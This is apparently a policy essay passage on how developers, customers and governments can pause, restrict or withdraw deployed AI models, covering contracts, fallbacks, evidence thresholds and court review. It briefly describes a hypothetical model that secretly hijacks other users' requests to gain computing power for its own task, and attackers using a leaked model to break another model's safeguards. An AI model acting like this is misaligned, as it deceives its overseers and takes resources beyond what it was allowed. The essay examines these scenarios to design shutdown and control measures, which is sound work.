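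Some people calling for stronger AI laws oppose safe harbours for developers that follow the rules and still cause harm. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its Advanced AI Framework that complying with federal rules should not give a developer immunity under state law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same point in November, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A short protection for turning a model off is compatible with that objection. It would also fill a gap in the AMA's proposed shield, which covers injuries from AI products that are in use.

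Developers may also worry that withdrawing a model will be taken as an admission of fault. American federal courts generally don't let claimants use a later safety measure to prove earlier negligence or a defect, whereas the EU's new product liability directive makes recalls relevant evidence. Zhang and colleagues point to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Legislators could apply the same principle to pausing a model.

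### Laws and contracts that leave a way out

A statute is much less likely to block withdrawal if it specifies a task instead of a product. In 2008 Congress required many American railways to install positive train control, which automatically stops a train before certain kinds of accident. The law describes the accidents a system must prevent but doesn't name a product. Federal rules also usually let a train continue at a lower speed if the equipment fails during a journey.

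A law on AI in radiology could copy both features. It could require hospitals to find tumours with a stated level of accuracy, and let a hospital that has lost its model read fewer scans a day, starting with the urgent ones. Such a law would be harder to enforce than one requiring hospitals to buy a product, because an inspector can see immediately whether a hospital has bought it but needs good data to know how many tumours a hospital misses.

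Contracts can create an exit without legislation. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers list safety withdrawals in their terms as permitted actions and require customers with safety-critical uses to keep a fallback. They also suggest settling refunds and service credits before the model goes into use, so that the cost doesn't deter a developer from acting. The GSA clause for federal AI purchases gives only the government an express right to suspend. A more balanced clause would:

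- let either side suspend the model if it reasonably believes that continued use could cause serious harm;
- stop the customer's fees while the model is off;
- require the side that suspends to share its evidence within a few days;
- end the suspension on a fixed date unless an independent evaluator agrees that the danger remains.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to have tested exit plans for technology services that support their critical functions, and contracts that allow time for a transition. Those rules mainly help customers leave a supplier, but an AI clause would also need to help suppliers withdraw a model. Customers would want a lower price for a service that could end suddenly, or insurance against its loss.

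They might also suspect the developer's motives. A developer could call a shutdown a safety measure when it wanted to drop an unprofitable contract or put pressure on a customer, which is roughly what the Pentagon feared from Anthropic. The contract could reduce this danger by allowing a safety suspension only if the developer also withdraws the model from every other customer facing the same risk.

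### Fallbacks that staff have practised

A right to stop using an AI model does little for a hospital that can't read its scans without it. American hospitals test their emergency generators every month, and they could test their radiologists' ability to work without AI the same way.

In the hospital example, five radiologists read 350 scans a day with the model and could read only 250 without it. One unaided day a month would therefore leave 100 scans unread each month, or 1,200 a year. That is about 1.4% of the hospital's total if it reads scans 250 days a year, so a little overtime or outside help would cover it. But twelve days without AI could also mean two or three more missed cancers a year among patients with clear lungs. The hospital could avoid most of these misses by running the model over the same scans at the end of the day, before it sends out the reports. Staff would still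 learn how fast they can work without the model and stay in practice.

The same idea works for regulators. *Taking control* (2023) proposed an international AI body that would run emergency drills to measure how long officials took to halt a training run or withdraw access to a deployed model. Zhang and colleagues recommend tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through past incidents and near misses. These are cheaper but less revealing, because a discussion would probably not show that the hospital is 100 scans a day short.

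O'Brien and colleagues warn that for some tasks, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting AI's role from the start may be wiser than relying on a fallback.

A second supplier is another fallback. When IBM designed its personal computer around an Intel processor, it wanted a second company to be able to make the chip in case Intel could not deliver. A hospital could run a rival model on a tenth of its scans, which would keep the approvals current and let radiologists learn what mistakes the rival makes. The hospital would have to pay for and validate both products. The rival might also have the same fault as the main model, but the hospital could check this beforehand by running both on a few thousand old scans and comparing which tumours they miss.

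Keeping the previous version of the same model ready is simpler, because it already works with the hospital's software and the radiologists know it. Switching back to it would work for the chest-scan fault if the latest update caused the fault. The developer would have to maintain the older version, keep its approvals valid and guard it from theft, and good security takes time. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its models' weights and improve the new model's alignment.

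Going back to an earlier version of a model doesn't help if that version has the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that secretly takes over other users' requests to get more computing power for a task of its own. The developer shuts it down and doesn't bring back any earlier model until it knows whether that model would do the same thing.

### Restricting before shutting down

If a developer can restrict a model precisely, it can act on weaker evidence, because a false alarm will do less damage. In O'Brien and colleagues' example, a developer learns that somebody has used its model to design a dangerous pathogen. It keeps the model available to approved safety-critical users and moves everyone else to an older one until it has fixed the problem. In a much less serious real case, noted by Zhang and colleagues, Google paused the Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of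 people in February 2024 after a problem with its output. Similarly, the drug natalizumab returned under the TOUCH programme, which let doctors give it only under strict conditions.

To restrict a model by user, the developer has to know who its users are, as Anthropic found when the Fable 5 order came. Checking identities in advance would solve that problem, but it costs money and reduces users' privacy, and people who ask a chatbot sensitive questions might reasonably object.

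Attackers can also get around a partial restriction. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, attackers use one company's leaked model to break through the safeguards of another company's model. The second company considers keeping its approved customers connected, but shuts the model down completely because it realises that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

Notice periods need an exception for models found to be dangerous. Under the American WARN Act, large employers must normally give 60 days' notice before closing a plant. An employer that could not reasonably have foreseen the closure can give less, but must give as much notice as it can and explain why. AI laws and contracts could use the same rule, so that a developer could stop a dangerous model immediately and send its explanation the same day. Some developers would be tempted to call every inconvenient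 retirement an emergency. It would help to penalize false explanations and require developers to show the regulator what they had found.

### What developers can prepare themselves

O'Brien and colleagues wrote an early account of how a developer should prepare to pause or withdraw a model, based on how companies respond to cyberattacks. In their account, the developer decides in advance what could go wrong and what evidence should trigger each response. It then watches for that evidence, acts on it, and afterwards repairs the model and studies what happened. It also warns customers in order of urgency, so a hospital is told before someone who uses the model to write emails.

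The plan has to specify who can turn the model off. In the scenario where the model takes over other users' requests, 15% of answers suddenly become unrelated to the questions. An automatic rule cuts off most users once unsatisfactory answers pass 3%. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team shuts the model down completely without waiting for permission. O'Brien and colleagues compare this shared authority to the cord that any Toyota production worker can pull to stop the line. Sharing authority has a clear advantage over leaving the decision to executives, who feel the commercial pressure most, but it also makes mistaken shutdowns more likely.

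Commercial pressure can keep a developer from following a good withdrawal plan. Lotz reported that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If one developer withdraws a model and its competitors don't, it may lose customers permanently. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could pool such losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. The club would need rules to stop members from taking more risks just because the others would share the losses.

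Voluntary promises have not been very reliable. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty companies that signed safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 failed to publish the frameworks they had promised. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that the problem required collective action.

Zhang and colleagues therefore want binding rules, and they show how these could fit into China's emergency response system. Developers would decide beforehand which capabilities were dangerous and what safeguards each would require. In an emergency they would suspend or restrict access, and afterwards they would investigate without assigning blame. Zhang and colleagues focus more on preventing disasters than on limiting the damage, so they say little about users who can't manage without a suspended model. China's regulators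 have already acted against a widely used product. In early 2026 they restricted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies over data security concerns.

Amodei's November proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also focus on prevention. They outline a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators working inside AI companies. It would also slow the development of the most advanced models and limit how quickly AI can be used to improve itself. Parekh explains that the government could block a release or even an internal training run. Amodei rejects a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

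Catching a fault during training avoids the problem of dependence, because no hospital relies on the model yet. But testing won't catch everything, and these proposals offer little to a hospital that discovers a fault in its third year of using the model. Anthropic's June framework does cover models already in use, and in extreme cases it would let a government agency seek restrictions on access to them. But it applies only to catastrophic risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and automated AI research, so the agency could not use it against a model that misses tumours.

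### When stopping is too easy

Rules that encourage withdrawal will also encourage some unnecessary withdrawals. Suppose the chest-scan model works well for everyone, but the hospital gets ten false alarms a year that it works poorly for patients with scarred lungs. If the hospital turns the model off for a week each time, it will miss about 12 extra cancers that year, compared with about one extra if it instead restricts the model to patients with clear lungs for that week. The hospital can therefore restrict the model in response to weak warnings, but it needs better evidence to shut the model down fully.

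Frequent false alarms also cause what O'Brien and colleagues call "alert fatigue", in which staff see so many warnings that they stop taking them seriously. The researchers recommend a low threshold for gentle measures, such as filtering some outputs, and a high one for a shutdown.

A reliable way to withdraw models could also make developers less careful before release. O'Brien and colleagues worry that competition pushes companies to play down risks so they can launch sooner, and to count on fixing problems afterwards. Making developers give refunds and keeping them liable for the original fault would help. The hospital could still lose out, because a refund of its fees might be far less than the cost of overtime and delayed scans.

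A government with the power to withdraw models could use it against companies it dislikes. The San Francisco ruling that the government had retaliated against Anthropic makes this a realistic concern. A secret process makes such abuse harder to prove. Amodei wants Congress to define a procedure so that officials cannot make what Parekh summarises as arbitrary, secretive calls.

Anthropic's framework lists several ways to limit the agency. One is to make it ask a court for restrictions instead of imposing them itself. Another is to let it act only on listed grounds, such as missing safety reports or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own opinion of the danger. The agency could also be required to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could get a fast review by a judge.

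Anthropic has an interest in limiting a regulator's power over its own products, but most of these limits are sensible. The restriction to listed grounds is the most doubtful. If researchers discovered a new danger the week after an evaluation cleared the model, the agency might have no ground to act until somebody finished another evaluation. Letting the agency demand an urgent evaluation would close most of this gap.

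### How much evidence, and who checks it

The right amount of evidence depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *q* be the probability that a warning is correct, *H* the harm that stopping would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm that stopping would cause if it isn't. Stopping is better when

*q > C ÷ (H + C)*

For the scarred-lung warning, *H* is 18 missed cancers a year and *C* is 6, so the threshold is one in four. If a general-purpose model might help somebody kill 10,000 people, and pausing it would cause 10 deaths because hospitals and emergency services use it, the threshold falls to about one in a thousand.

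That is a good reason to act early on catastrophic risks, but officials could justify almost any shutdown by imagining a large enough disaster. An emergency order should therefore require evidence that outsiders can check. An independent evaluator should be able to reproduce the dangerous behaviour and should test whether the model gives people substantially more help than they could get elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues recommend experiments that measure this difference. Such a test would have shown in June how much Fable 5 added to what other public models could already do.

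These rules could work together as follows:

| Action | Evidence needed | Time limit before review | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or deployer restricts the model | An error others can reproduce, or a documented pattern of errors | 30 days | Independent evaluator |
| Developer or deployer pauses it fully | Good reason to think the fallback is safer, or that the harm could be irreversible | 14 days | Independent evaluator and regulator |
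| Government issues an emergency order | An outside test showing a risk of grave harm that a restriction would not prevent | 14 days | Court |
| Government withdraws it permanently | Proof that the danger is more likely than not to outweigh the benefits | Hearing comes first | Court |

The 14 days come from the American rule on suspending doctors, and another short period might work just as well. Users and other affected people should be able to give evidence at each review, so that the reviewer hears from patients with scarred lungs as well as from hospitals that want the model back.

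In Anthropic's framework, an emergency restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. This protects developers from restrictions the government never has to justify, but it could return a dangerous model to use simply because the court was busy. A judge should be able to extend the order once, after reading the evidence. The repeated emergency orders for the Campbell coal plant show why unlimited extensions would be a mistake.

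Bringing a model back should require stronger evidence than pausing it, but the process has to be quick. In 2020 several companies paused COVID-19 vaccine and drug trials after participants fell ill. O'Brien and colleagues describe how a company or an independent safety board could stop a trial. The board then investigated and advised on whether to restart, and regulators reviewed its advice. One AstraZeneca trial could continue only once regulators in five countries had agreed. A developer that expects so many separate approvals will be reluctant to pause a model, so regulators should agree in advance to accept one another's tests.
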